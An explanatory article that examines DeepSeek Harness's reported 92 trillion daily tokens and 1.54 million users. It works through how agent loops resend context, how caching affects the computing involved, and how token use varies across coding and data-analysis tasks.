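# DeepSeek Harness and its 92 trillion tokens a day: what the figure counts and how much computing it takes

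## What DeepSeek Harness is and how a model processes text

DeepSeek Harness is free, open-source software for running AI agents, made by the Hangzhou company DeepSeek. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a web search or a command line and reading their results. A harness is the software around the model that supplies the tools, runs the steps and keeps a record of them. In early November 2026, DeepSeek reported 1.54 million daily active users on its own service and consumption of about 92 trillion tokens a day, or roughly 60 million per user, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Harness Releases DAU Data for First Time, Topping 1.5 Million* (2026). The amount of computing this takes depends on how such a system processes each token.

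### Tokens, requests and context

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, often a short word or part of a longer one. The sentence "The server restarted overnight." might be five tokens, four for the words and one for the full stop. A rarer word such as "untranslatable" might take three: "un", "translat" and "able". How a model splits text depends on its vocabulary, a list of tokens that its developers fix before training. In ordinary English prose, a token averages about three quarters of a word. Program code and tables of numbers, which agents read a lot of, usually break into more tokens than prose of the same length.

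When software sends a request to a model, the input tokens are everything the model reads in that request, and the output tokens are everything it writes in reply. Output includes the answer the user sees, the reasoning that DeepSeek's current models can write before answering, and tool calls such as "open this file" or "run this command".

The context is all the text that the software sends with one request. The V4 models that DeepSeek released in 2026 accept a context of up to one million tokens, according to the company's model card. Few people will ever type that much, but an agent that opens long files can reach the limit in an afternoon.

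Programs use these models through DeepSeek's official API, which is a paid service. An API (application programming interface) is a fixed way for one program to make requests of another. A program sends the context to DeepSeek's servers, which send back the output. DeepSeek charges the customer by the token, at different rates for input and output.

A model keeps no memory between requests. Training fixes its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and answering a request does not change them. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, gets "Canberra", and then asks how many people live there. The model cannot tell from the second question alone what "there" refers to. The chat program therefore sends the first question, the answer and the second question together as one context. At the third question, it sends all of that again with the second answer and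 the third question added, so the server processes a separate, longer document each time.

An agent's record grows faster than a chat's because it also includes tool results and the model's reasoning. *DeepSeek-V4-Pro Gets Refreshed*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, explains that once a request to V4 Pro involves tools, later requests must include the earlier reasoning or the API rejects them. A token that the model wrote once can therefore return as input in dozens of later requests, adding to the total each time.

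### Reading, writing and storing

Inference means running a trained model to answer requests, and it has two stages. In the first, called prefill, the model processes the input. All of the input is available from the start, so the chips can process thousands of tokens in parallel and spend most of their time on arithmetic.

During decode, the model writes its output one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. At every step the chips have to fetch parameters from memory again, but they do relatively little arithmetic with them. Services reduce this inefficiency by generating tokens for many users in the same step, but an output token still usually takes more chip time than an input token.

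The KV cache links the two stages. For each token, the layers of the network compute keys and values, which are sets of numbers the model uses when it processes later tokens. These numbers stay the same when more text follows, so the service stores them in the KV cache. Otherwise, the model would have to reprocess the whole context for every token it writes. A service can also keep the cache after the reply ends. If the next request begins with the same text, the model can skip prefill for that part. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), the company began using disks for this purpose in August 2024.

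Input tokens are called cached input when the service reuses their stored results, and uncached input when the model must compute them afresh. The cache is not a memory in the sense above, because the software still has to send the full text every time. It saves only computation. Cached and uncached tokens count the same in a plain total, although uncached tokens take far more computation.

### The program

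Harness automates this sending and resending. It builds the first context from a system prompt (standing instructions to the model), descriptions of the available tools and the user's task. The model replies with either an answer or a tool call. If it is a tool call, Harness carries it out, adds the result to the record and sends the model a new request. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call or the user stops it. DeepSeek's product page describes the record as an append-only session log, which means that new entries go at the end and old ones stay unchanged. The log holds the system prompts, reasoning, tool calls and results, as well as the scheduling of subagents (further agents that take on parts of a task). A user can search the log, replay it, resume a session from it or branch off from an earlier point.

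DeepSeek was using the program before releasing it. The company's change log for 31 July 2026 lists coding scores for V4 Flash that it measured in the "minimal mode" of the then-unreleased Harness. Version 0.1 came out on 13 August as a preview for developers, with the source code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, including commercially. Three days later the project had 124,089 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, according to noze's *DeepSeek Harness* (2026), a close reading of the published code. Stars are bookmarks, so they show interest more than use. Running version 0.1 required installing a programming environment and typing a command, which deters most people.

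That changed on 29 September, when DeepSeek released version 0.2 with ordinary installers for macOS and Windows. *刚刚，DeepSeek Harness桌面端上线，梁文锋开送Token了* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi (智东西), describes how the product expanded from programming to office work, letting users give it documents, spreadsheets or PDFs and ask for summaries, charts or slides. Version 0.2 also added an optional plugin that runs tasks on a schedule, so an agent can use tokens while the user is away. For a limited time, eligible users who logged in received a credit of 6 yuan, a little under one US dollar.

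The login matters for the statistics because an office worker who installs Harness and logs in becomes a user of the official API, quite possibly without having heard of it. When the technology site ifanr (爱范儿) tried the desktop version in *DeepSeek Harness桌面版实测* (2026), the program connected to an account on DeepSeek's developer platform and drew on the balance there, while conversations from the DeepSeek chat app stayed separate.

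DeepSeek's slogan for the design is "Everything is a plugin". The central component is Cordis, a framework that loads and unloads plugins and tracks their dependencies. The rest comes as plugins: the connection to the model, the tools, the storage, the sandboxes (closed-off areas in which an agent can run code), the user interface and the agent loop (the cycle of requests and tool calls). noze's reading shows that a developer can replace the loop by changing one entry in a configuration file. The slogan goes a little further than the documentation, which marks 26 of 56 services as intended points of extension and 29 as core, including the session log, and gives the agent loop its own label. Still, two installations of Harness can differ a good deal in how many requests they make for the same task.

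Harness comes with four presets:

- Standard mode has the full set of tools and suits most tasks.
- Code mode, which the desktop version labels PTC, lets the model write a short program that makes a whole series of tool calls. 机器之心's *DeepSeek Harness出桌面版了！*, a hands-on report on an early desktop build, recommends it for batch work. One program can stand in for several separate requests, which should save tokens.
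- Minimal mode leaves the model a command line and a file editor. DeepSeek uses it for benchmarks, where elaborate tools would blur the comparison between models.
- Creator mode is for building new plugins, and new modes out of them.

The same hands-on report lists settings for how many subagents an agent may start and how many levels deep they may go. Each subagent makes its own requests, so these settings directly affect token use.

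The connection to the model is a plugin, so Harness does not need DeepSeek's models. By default it connects to DeepSeek's official API, but the user can enter the address of any compatible service, including other companies that host DeepSeek's openly published models. Harness also works with models on the user's own machine. noze found no code in the repository for running a model locally, so this requires a separate program. Ollama makes one such program, and its guide, *DeepSeek Harness*, gives a single command that starts Harness with Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 model.

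DeepSeek's servers receive none of these requests. The published user count is based on connections to the company's own servers, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek’s AI Agent Platform Hits 1.54 Million Daily Users* (2026), so it excludes anyone who runs Harness only on other services. Other tools, such as OpenAI's coding agent Codex, can also send requests to DeepSeek's API, and that use is part of DeepSeek's business but not part of Harness.

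### The models behind the official API

Harness has mostly used three DeepSeek models on the official API. All three are mixture-of-experts models, in which most of the parameters sit in separate groups called "experts" and the model selects only a few experts for each token. Developers therefore give two sizes for these models, the total number of parameters and the number active for any one token.

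| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Flash | Preview 24 April 2026, official version 31 July | 284 billion | 13 billion |
| V4 Pro | Preview 24 April 2026, official version 13 August | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
| V4.1 Flash | 10 September 2026, updated 17 October | 552 billion | 8 billion for input, 16 billion for output |

The sizes of the two V4 models come from DeepSeek's model card, and those of V4.1 Flash come from its release announcement (DeepSeek, 2026). Some sources give slightly higher totals. NVIDIA (2026) lists the July version of V4 Flash at 304 billion parameters. The Batch explains that V4 Pro is similarly listed at 1.7 trillion instead of 1.6 trillion when the count includes an add-on for speculative decoding, in which a small component predicts several tokens ahead and the main model checks the predictions together. *DeepSeek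 V4.1 Flash*, vLLM's guide to running the model on one's own hardware, counts a further 196 billion parameters in a memory where the model looks up short runs of tokens, which DeepSeek's total of 552 billion does not include.

The computing work depends mostly on the active parameters. Processing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition for each active parameter, while inactive parameters take up memory but add no arithmetic. By this rule, V4 Pro needs about 98 billion operations per token, and V4.1 Flash needs about 16 billion for an uncached input token and 32 billion for an output token. This difference between input and output tokens is new with V4.1 Flash, whose 40 layers are divided into a 20-layer encoder and a 20-layer decoder. The design suits agents, which read far more than they write.

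The rule leaves out attention, the step in which each token draws on the keys and values of earlier tokens. The computation for attention grows with the length of the context, and DeepSeek has worked to reduce it. With a context of a million tokens, V4 Pro needs 27 percent of the computation per token that V3.2, released in December 2025, needed, and 10 percent of the memory for keys and values (the KV cache). V4.1 Flash's KV cache takes a quarter of the fast memory on the chips and an eighth of the disk space that the previous generation's took.

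V4.1 Flash replaced V4 Flash on the day of its release. DeepSeek also planned to retire V4 Pro and send all its requests to V4.1 Flash from 14 September, but kept V4 Pro available after users asked for it. In early November, Harness users on the official API could therefore choose between V4.1 Flash and V4 Pro. Most of the tokens probably went through V4.1 Flash, because DeepSeek promotes it as the better and cheaper of the two and tuned it for Harness in the October update. The company has not published the split. This matters for any estimate because an uncached input token takes about six times as much arithmetic on V4 Pro as on V4.1 Flash.

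## What DeepSeek reported and what the number counts

DeepSeek's Harness team published the figures in a Chinese-language post on the evening of 5 November 2026, and the company repeated them on X on 8 November. *DeepSeek Harness 官宣日活达154万，日消耗92 万亿Token* (刘, 2026) reported on the first evening that Harness had reached 1.54 million daily active users and about 92 trillion tokens a day as of 4 November, counting users of the official API. Bloomberg and *DeepSeek Harness reports over 1.5 million daily active users* (Zhang, 2026), published in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, both drew on the X post, so the figures in their 9 November stories were five days old. DeepSeek does not appear to have given a newer count.

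The token count and the user count both cover only the official API, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek Harness日活达154万，第三方插件增至3.5万个* (2026). It is therefore reasonable to divide one by the other. A person who splits work between DeepSeek and another provider presumably counts as a user, but DeepSeek can directly measure only the tokens that pass through its own servers.

It is less clear what DeepSeek means by an active user. If it counts accounts, an office that shares one account counts as one user, and a person with two accounts counts as two. Someone who asks one question probably counts the same as someone whose scheduled tasks run all night.

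DeepSeek also reported about 35,000 third-party plugins, and said that about 60 percent of active users had made or installed at least one. Some coverage left out "or installed", including 凤凰网's *六成用户自己造插件* (2026), which retells Bloomberg's story under a title meaning "six in ten users build their own plugins". It is very unlikely that so many did. Sixty percent of 1.54 million is about 920,000 people, and if each had built a plugin there would be far more than 35,000, unless nearly all the plugins stayed private. Most of the 60 percent must have installed someone else's plugin. Even so, much of the reported use comes from installations that people have modified.

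### How fast the use grew

DeepSeek released user figures for three dates. Yicai Global describes each figure as an average over the week ending on that date.

| Week ended | Daily active users | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September | 271,000 | Desktop version available for the last two days |
| 7 October | 429,000 | National Day holiday in China |
| 4 November | 1.54 million | No national holiday |

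TMTPost's *DeepSeek Harness首次披露* (2026) instead describes the September point as a seven-day average and 4 November as a single day. All three points are more likely to be weekly averages, because a company that plots a series normally uses one measure throughout. The three dates are all Wednesdays, which fits weekly averages but would also fit single-day figures. 刘 reported a very similar sentence on the first evening without the words "single day", so TMTPost may have added them.

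The difference affects the figure per user because the number of users was rising quickly. It grew 3.6-fold from the week of 7 October to the week of 4 November, or about 38 percent a week. If that growth was smooth, there were about 1.76 million users on 4 November, about 14 percent above the average for the week. If the 92 trillion tokens are a single day's total and the 1.54 million users are a weekly average, each user would have consumed about 52 million tokens that day instead of 60 million. If the reverse is true, the figure would be about 68 million. Growth had probably slowed by November, which would narrow this range.

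The starting points also make the growth hard to interpret. Five of the seven days behind the September figure came before the desktop release, when people still had to type commands to use Harness, so that figure mostly counts developers. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) places 30 September right before China's National Day holidays, which begin on 1 October and usually last a week. The October figure therefore comes from a period when many Chinese offices were closed. Some of the later increase must be people returning to work and trying a program that had come out just before they left. Harness gained well over a million daily users in five weeks, but the series is a poor basis for projecting future growth.

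Several published growth figures do not match the series. The rise from 271,000 to 1.54 million is a factor of 5.7, or an increase of 468 percent, so 凤凰网's "nearly sixfold" is right. *DeepSeek Harness active users quadruple as plugin ecosystem expands* (Chang, 2026) reports that the number more than quadrupled in less than three months. Possibly an increase of 4.7 times the starting number was reported as a quadrupling, and the three months were counted from the August launch, for which DeepSeek gave no user count. DoNews' *DeepSeek Harness日活达154万，插件生态超3.5万个* (2026) gives growth of 545 percent since the desktop launch, which would require a starting point of about 239,000, a number not among the three figures. DoNews discloses that an AI model wrote the item, so the 468 percent calculated from DeepSeek's own numbers is the safer figure.

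### Sixty million tokens per user

Dividing 92 trillion tokens by 1.54 million users gives 59.7 million tokens per user per day. Journalists did this division themselves to get the widely repeated "60 million", which Zhang marks as an estimate by Global Times. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 45 million English words, or 500 novels of 90,000 words each. For the whole service, 92 trillion tokens a day averages about 1.06 billion tokens a second, so the rate in busy hours must be higher.

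The average is a poor guide to how much a typical user consumes. If 95 percent of users consumed 5 million tokens each, the other 5 percent, some 77,000 people, would have to consume about 1.1 billion each to bring the average to 59.7 million. They would account for 92 percent of all tokens, while the median user would consume 5 million. This distribution is invented, but it is consistent with what DeepSeek has disclosed.

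The median is at most about 119 million tokens a day, and it has no useful lower limit. The upper limit is twice the average, because at least half of the users consume the median amount or more, so the average must be at least half the median.

With software of this kind, a small share of users probably consumes most of the tokens. People can type only so many questions in a day, whereas an agent and its subagents can keep making requests after the user has gone home. One developer running a dozen agents can easily use more tokens than hundreds of people who each ask for a summary of a PDF. Tian Feng, the president of the Fast Think Institute, told Global Times that the consumption per user suggests a move from "one-question, one-answer" exchanges to long-running autonomous work. Such work plausibly accounts for most of the tokens, though most users may not be doing it.

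### Whether the total includes cached input

DeepSeek did not explain which tokens make up the 92 trillion. The amount of computing needed to process that many tokens depends heavily on how many of them are cached input. Coverage has often treated the total as a direct measure of computing. For example, the 凤凰网 article about plugins calls it the first evidence that agents are pushing demand for computing power to a new level.

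Operating data that DeepSeek released on 1 December make a rough test possible. According to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026), requests to V4.1 Flash on one type of Huawei machine averaged 98,440 input tokens, and 97.2 percent of the input was cached. That leaves about 2,760 uncached tokens per request. The number of requests it takes to reach 60 million tokens depends on which of these tokens DeepSeek counts:

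| Tokens counted | Per request | Requests per user per day | Average interval over 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All input | 98,440 | about 610 | 2 minutes 22 seconds |
| Uncached input only | 2,760 | about 21,800 | 4 seconds |
| Uncached input and output, assuming 1,000 output tokens per request | 3,760 | about 16,000 | 5 seconds |

Six hundred requests a day is a lot for a person but not for an agent, which makes a new request after almost every tool call. Over an eight-hour working day, that is about one request every 47 seconds. Heavy users running several agents could make many more and raise the average.

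If DeepSeek counted only uncached input, the average user would have to generate a request every four seconds, day and night. Some users surely reach that rate, but it is very hard to believe as an average over 1.54 million people, many of whom had installed the program only weeks before.

Adding output to the count does not help much. In the December data, a single output stream ran at 137.9 tokens a second. At that speed the model needs more than seven seconds to write 1,000 tokens, longer than the five-second interval in the last row of the table, so the average user would need more than one agent writing without a break. A stream that ran all day would produce at most 11.9 million tokens, so 60 million output tokens per user would take five streams.

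Prices also suggest that the figure includes cached input. DeepSeek charges for both cached and uncached input, so it has reason to count both when it reports consumption. *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码，单卡每小时收入118元，国产算力大模型全链条跑通* (大G看科技, 2026) gives the price of uncached input as 1 yuan per million tokens. If the average user's 60 million tokens a day were all uncached, they would cost at least 60 yuan, ten times the credit that DeepSeek was offering to attract people to the desktop version. Some professional developers would pay that, but 1.5 million people, including office workers trying the program out, probably would not.

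As 大G看科技 notes, the December data cover only two hours, one type of machine and one model. They also date from four weeks after the Harness count and include all the traffic those machines handled, not just requests from Harness. The 80 percent load in the same data is an assumption, but this test does not use it.

The average length of a Harness request may well be different, which would change every row of the table. If requests average 30,000 tokens and DeepSeek counts all input, the average user would make 2,000 a day. But at a cache hit rate of 97.2 percent, users would have to make about 36 times as many requests if DeepSeek counts only uncached input, whatever the length of the requests.

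The result is more sensitive to the hit rate. If only 80 percent of Harness input came from the cache, counting only uncached tokens would imply about 3,000 requests a day. At 50 percent, it would imply about 1,200, which is no longer absurd. But rates that low are unlikely because Harness keeps an append-only log, so each request in a session normally begins with the text of the previous one.

Most of the 92 trillion tokens are therefore probably cached input, meaning text that the model had already processed in earlier requests. This is an inference from the size of the numbers and from data on the wider service, and DeepSeek has not confirmed it.

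### What DeepSeek did not disclose

A direct calculation of the computing behind the 92 trillion would need several figures that DeepSeek has not published:

- The shares of input and output. Even a small change in the output share can matter.
- The cache hit rate for Harness. The 97.2 percent comes from the wider service. A rate of 95 percent may sound similar, but it would leave nearly twice as many input tokens to compute afresh.
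- The split between V4.1 Flash and V4 Pro.
- The kinds of task. Programming, research and office work differ in how much text an agent reads and how long it runs.
- The division between free and paid use. Some users had the introductory credit, and DeepSeek plans to give tokens to plugin authors, although in early November it was still only collecting expressions of interest in that programme.
- The distribution across users, such as a median or the share of the heaviest 1 percent.
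- Any earlier token total. The user series has three points, but there is only one figure for tokens, so it is impossible to tell whether consumption per user rose or fell as the desktop version brought in new people.

Amplifying's *deepseek harness* (2026), an entry in an index of coding agents, notes that no outside auditor has checked the figures either. In early November, Amplifying recorded 277,376 GitHub stars for Harness, more than twice as many as in mid-August, and about 827,000 downloads a week from npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages. These numbers are consistent with wide use, but they cannot confirm 1.54 million daily users. One person or an automated system can download a package many times, and the npm count excludes other ways of installing Harness. Some trackers estimate an agent's use from the code it leaves in public projects, but Harness works under the developer's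 own identity, and Amplifying found no output it could attribute to Harness.

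## How an agent gets through tens of millions of tokens a day

An agent can use 60 million tokens a day for one person because it sends the same text to the model many times. Suppose a user asks Harness to find out why a web shop sometimes charges a customer twice. The first request contains the system prompt, the tool descriptions, any standing instructions for the project and the user's question. Together these might come to 20,000 tokens. The model replies with some brief reasoning and a tool call that searches the code for the word "charge". Harness runs the search and adds the reasoning, the tool call and the results to its record. If these take 1,500 tokens, the second request has 21,500 tokens, because it also contains everything from the first.

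The model then issues a call to open one of the files the search found, and the third request is 23,000 tokens long. Next, the agent might run a test that reproduces the double charge, edit the code, get an error message, edit again and run another test. Each step lengthens the record and leads to another request containing all of it. OpenAI's Codex works the same way. According to Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), each request begins with the exact text of the previous one, and a single user message can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

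If every step adds 1,500 tokens, a task of 100 steps runs up these totals:

| Request | Tokens sent | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 21,500 | 41,500 |
| 3 | 23,000 | 64,500 |
| 10 | 33,500 | 267,500 |
| 50 | 93,500 | 2,837,500 |
| 100 | 168,500 | 9,425,000 |

### How the total grows

Let c be the length of the first request, a the number of tokens that each step adds, and n the number of requests. The requests then have lengths c, c + a, c + 2a and so on, up to c + (n − 1)a. Their sum is:

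total input = n·c + a·n(n − 1)/2

The first term counts the starting text, which the agent sends n times. The second term counts the text added at each step. The agent resends text from the first step in all n − 1 later requests, text from the second step in n − 2, and so on.

With c = 20,000, a = 1,500 and n = 100, the first term is 2 million and the second about 7.4 million, for a total of about 9.4 million input tokens. The final context holds 168,500 tokens, so the agent has sent each of them 56 times on average. These values are illustrative. In a real session, one step might add 50 tokens and the next 20,000.

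About six such sessions add up to 60 million tokens. Fewer, longer sessions can reach the same total because the second term grows roughly with the square of n. Doubling the example to 200 steps raises its total to 33.9 million tokens, 3.6 times as much. A single session of about 270 steps would reach 60 million, and its context would still be less than half of the million tokens that DeepSeek's models accept.

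An agent working in 100-step sessions could get through 60 million tokens in less than two hours at the pace recorded in *DeepSeek Harness Review* (Fidanov, 2026). Fidanov gave Harness a small programming job, using V4 Flash on the servers of the hosting company DeepInfra. The agent took 39 steps in 6 minutes and 23 seconds, or about ten seconds per step. When Fidanov asked for changes in the same session, the second round took about as long as the first but cost seven cents instead of three, because every request now included the first round too.

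### How the example compares with real use

The requests in the example average 94,250 tokens, close to the 98,440 in DeepSeek's December data, though that data covers more than Harness. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found somewhat shorter requests, with a median of 68,000 input tokens, in a sample of 13.5 million sessions with the coding agent of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant. The sessions came from one week in June 2026. On average, 76 percent of the input was conversation history and tool messages, and the other 24 percent was instructions and other background. The starting text in the example makes up a similar share of the total, 21 percent.

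A hundred steps is a long session, however. The median Copilot session had 15 requests and lasted about four minutes, and only a tenth of sessions had more than about 100 requests. With the values of c and a above, a 15-request session uses around 460,000 tokens, so a user would need about 130 such sessions to reach 60 million.

The totals per person also suggest that most people use far less than the Harness average. The median Copilot user in the sample sent 3.2 million input tokens in the whole week, and the user at the 90th percentile sent 38 million. The average Harness user uses more in a day than nine in ten of these developers did in a week. Part of the gap may arise because the sample could have missed some of a person's sessions and includes people who opened Copilot on only one day of the week. But a few very heavy users probably explain much of the Harness average. In the Copilot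 data, 9 percent of users typically assigned long jobs that took about 1.1 million tokens per message, while people who only asked questions used 23,000 per message.

The formula counts the model's output only when it returns as input in a later request, but this leaves out very little. The median Copilot request produced 247 output tokens, and the ratio of input to output was above 275 to 1, though the true ratio is lower because the output count excludes reasoning. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) found that the median request at the software company JetBrains sent about 400 times as many tokens as it received.

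Even on the same task, an agent's token use can vary widely from one run to the next. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2, on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs with tests that check the repair. Each model tried each problem four times, always in the OpenHands harness. The longest of the four runs typically used about twice as many tokens as the shortest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. An agent that guesses wrong early on can end up reading a dozen irrelevant files, all of which then stay in the record.

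A task's token use is also hard to predict. About 7 percent of the bugs that experts expected to fix in under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average bug they expected to take over an hour. The models also consistently underestimated their own token use when Bai and colleagues asked them to predict it before starting.

Token use also depends on the harness. Composio's *Finding the Best Harness for DeepSeek V4 Flash* compares eight harnesses running the same DeepSeek model. Average use ranged from about 192,000 tokens per task in Hermes to 1.4 million in Prime Agent, with Claude Code at 742,000. Some of this sevenfold difference may arise because the harnesses do not all count tokens the same way.

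### Coding and data analysis

Amplifying notes that the Harness total covers both programming and other work, but the split is unknown. The choice of tool is a poor guide to the task. In a survey at JetBrains, technical staff reported using coding agents to process and analyse data in 52 percent of their evaluations, compared with 63 percent for writing code.

A coding agent spends much of its time finding out how a program works. Reading files made up 35 percent of all tool calls in the Copilot data. The agent then edits the code, runs the tests, reads the log and edits again. Files and logs that enter the record early add the most tokens, because the agent sends them again at every later step. A 10,000-token log that arrives at step 5 of 100 is sent 95 more times and adds 950,000 tokens to the total, compared with 50,000 if it arrives at step 95.

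Users can therefore save many tokens by pointing the agent to the right file at the start, or by asking it to run one relevant test before the whole suite. A clear description of the problem also helps. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that replacing a full specification with a plain prose description of the same bug raised token use by 29.7 percent. The agent took more steps, presumably because it had to work out details the specification would have given.

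Starting a new session for each new task also reduces token use. In the example, two 50-step sessions use 5.7 million tokens in total, compared with 9.4 million for one 100-step session. Developers who keep a single conversation open all day resend the morning's work with every request in the afternoon. At JetBrains, engineers had longer sessions in the weeks when they used more tokens than expected from their output.

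Data analysis works differently because most of the data never needs to enter the context. The agent writes a query or a short program, the computer runs it on the full table, and the model reads only the result. The 344 data-analysis tasks in *AgenticDataBench* (2026) average 493 megabytes of data each. Reading all of it would take more than 100 million tokens per task, at roughly four characters per token, but average use ranged from 124,000 to 1.09 million tokens per task, depending on the model and harness.

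The total depends heavily on what the agent prints. Twenty rows are usually enough to show how a table is organised, but a carelessly written command can return thousands, which are then sent again with every later request. Even a few rows of a wide table can take up many tokens. Re-runs also add to the total. The user might want the figures by quarter instead of by month, then without one region, then with last year for comparison. Each change may need only a few lines of code, but the agent has to send the whole record again at least once to make it.

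Agents go through similar rounds of small corrections when they make charts. *SciVisAgentSkills* (2026) tested agents on a suite of tasks in ParaView, a program for visualising scientific data. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 used 39.5 million input tokens on the suite and wrote 425,000, or about 93 input tokens for each output token. The input total had a standard deviation of 6.6 million across three trials.

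Well-organised data can reduce token use. *Data Agents* (2026) compares an ordinary agent with one that has an organised description of the available tables and documents. On complex questions in the benchmark DABStep, the ordinary agent used 178,500 input tokens and the other used 27,600. The difference was smaller on simple questions, at 33,300 against 16,900. The ordinary agent probably used most of the extra tokens to explore the data. An analyst can avoid this by telling the agent which table holds the sales figures and what the column names mean.

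A typical coding task probably takes more tokens than a typical data question. In the SWE-bench experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 each used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per bug than GPT-5, so both averaged more than 1.5 million. No combination in AgenticDataBench averaged more than 1.1 million. The tests used different models and harnesses, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that office workers who joined after the desktop release use fewer tokens per task than the developers who joined earlier.

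### What multiplies the total

Long unattended runs are the simplest way to reach very high totals. Suppose a user sets Harness to check a mailbox every ten minutes, and each check takes ten requests in a new session. With the values above, one check uses 267,500 tokens, and a day's 144 checks use 38.5 million. A user who reads only an evening summary might not realize how many tokens the checks used.

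Subagents can reduce or increase token use. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests AI hardware, describes them as short-lived and starting with fresh context. That can save tokens, because a subagent does not carry the main agent's whole history. A main agent and four subagents taking 20 steps each use about 3.4 million tokens in total, compared with 9.4 million for one agent taking 100 steps. But subagents may also raise the total, because several can work at once and each may have to read the same files to understand its part of the job. Harness can also hand subtasks to Claude Code or Codex, according to Fidanov. When those agents use their own makers' models, the tokens do not pass through DeepSeek's API.

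Failed steps can use many tokens, mostly through the attempts to fix the error rather than the error message itself. In the Copilot data, a failed build typically added seven or eight times as much text as a successful one, but still only about 400 to 500 tokens. About 9 percent of user messages led to long series of failures and retries, with a median of 36 requests, compared with 9 for long stretches of reading code. In the example, going from 9 requests to 36 raises the total about sevenfold, from 234,000 to 1.67 million tokens.

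Reasoning text makes every step longer. If the model writes another 500 tokens of reasoning at each step and Harness sends them back, *a* rises from 1,500 to 2,000 and the 100-step total rises by a quarter, to 11.9 million. A new model can therefore change token use even when the work stays the same. When a new model became available at JetBrains, engineers who used it went through about 45 percent more tokens in weeks with the same number of commits (saved changes to the code).

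Plugins can lengthen the starting text. A plugin that gives the model new tools must describe them, and those descriptions go out with every request whether or not the model uses the tools. Another 10,000 tokens of descriptions would add a million tokens to the 100-step session, or about 11 percent. Tencent Cloud's *DeepSeek Harness to Enterprise Production* warns that registering dozens of tools this way bloats the context, though Tencent sells a product meant to solve the problem. Most active Harness users have at least one plugin, but many plugins change only the interface or storage and add nothing to the context.

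### What restrains it

When the record gets too long, an agent can replace the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. Copilot's summaries typically removed 73 percent of the input. If the agent in the example did this halfway through, the second 50 requests would start from about 26,000 tokens instead of 95,000. The total would fall from 9.4 million tokens to about 6.1 million, including the request that writes the summary.

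A summary can leave out a detail that the agent needs later. It also replaces text whose stored results the service could have reused, so summarizing reduces computing less than it reduces the token count. Agents therefore tend to summarize only when they are running short of space. In the Copilot data, 7.8 percent of sessions included a compaction, but these long sessions accounted for 44 percent of all tokens.

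A large context window lets the agent go longer before compacting its context. Leiphone's *万字长文拆解DeepSeek V4 Pro与Harness* (2026) reports that DeepSeek advises people who use its models in Claude Code to set automatic compaction at 768,000 tokens. A session growing by 1,500 tokens per step would take about 500 steps to reach that limit and would have sent 197 million tokens in total by then. If Harness users use similar settings, compaction will do little to limit their totals except in the longest sessions.

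Some harnesses drop old steps. DA-Agent, one of the harnesses in AgenticDataBench, keeps only the last 15, so its context stops growing once it reaches that limit. In the 100-step example, such a limit would cut the total to about 4.1 million tokens. DA-Agent was the most economical of the four harnesses with each of the three models tested, probably in part for this reason. However, the agent may forget why it rejected an approach 20 steps earlier and try it again.

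It is often better to keep unnecessary text out from the start. If the agent reads only the 500 relevant tokens of a 10,000-token file, it saves 9,500 tokens in that request and in every later one. The same applies to databases. *Agentic NL2SQL to Reduce Computational Costs* (2025) compares a system given descriptions of all tables with an agent that looks up only those it needs. With 319 tables, the agent used 4,264 tokens per question and the other system used 34,602.

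Combining tool calls, as in Harness's code mode, can save even more. Suppose each program the model writes replaces four steps of the example and returns all four results. The agent then makes 25 requests, each adding 6,000 tokens. The final context is almost as long as before, at 164,000 tokens, but the total falls from 9.4 million to 2.3 million because the agent sends the record only a quarter as often. This works for reading 20 similar spreadsheets, but not for finding a bug, where the model has to see each result before it can decide what to try next.

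Experiments suggest the same. *FlowPlan* (2026) compares several ways of saving tokens across six combinations of model and coding benchmark. Methods that avoided repeated exchanges with the model generally saved more than those that shortened the context but needed a lot of extra processing. In *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026), the most aggressive compression removed 38.4 percent of the tokens in Claude Code's tool results, but the bill rose by 6.8 percent. With parts of the results missing, the agent took extra steps to recover information and diagnose problems.

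More careful methods do save tokens. *TokenEconomizer* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents working through a series of tasks in one environment, where the same uses of tokens kept recurring. Its controller, which learns from earlier tasks, lowered average token use by 18 to 31 percent with similar success. But the growth in token use over a long session can easily outweigh that saving. Adding 20 steps to the 100-step example raises the total by 39 percent.

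### Whether more tokens bring better results

Using more tokens often does not make an agent more likely to succeed. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each problem by cost, the success rate rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. The most expensive runs contained many repeated views and edits of the same files, apparently because the agents had got stuck.

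*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found a similar pattern when agents repaired bugs that require changes in several places. Failed repairs used 32 percent more input tokens than successful ones in Codex, 44 percent more in Qwen Code and 440 percent more in Gemini CLI. The failures probably led to the extra token use, rather than the reverse, because an agent that has not found the answer keeps trying.

In data analysis, using more tokens sometimes helps a little. The best combination in AgenticDataBench, Codex with Kimi K2.5, scored 48.8 percent and used 1.09 million tokens per task. DA-Agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 46.1 percent and used 124,000. Codex with Kimi used almost nine times as many tokens to score 2.7 percentage points higher, but it cost less because Kimi's tokens are much cheaper.

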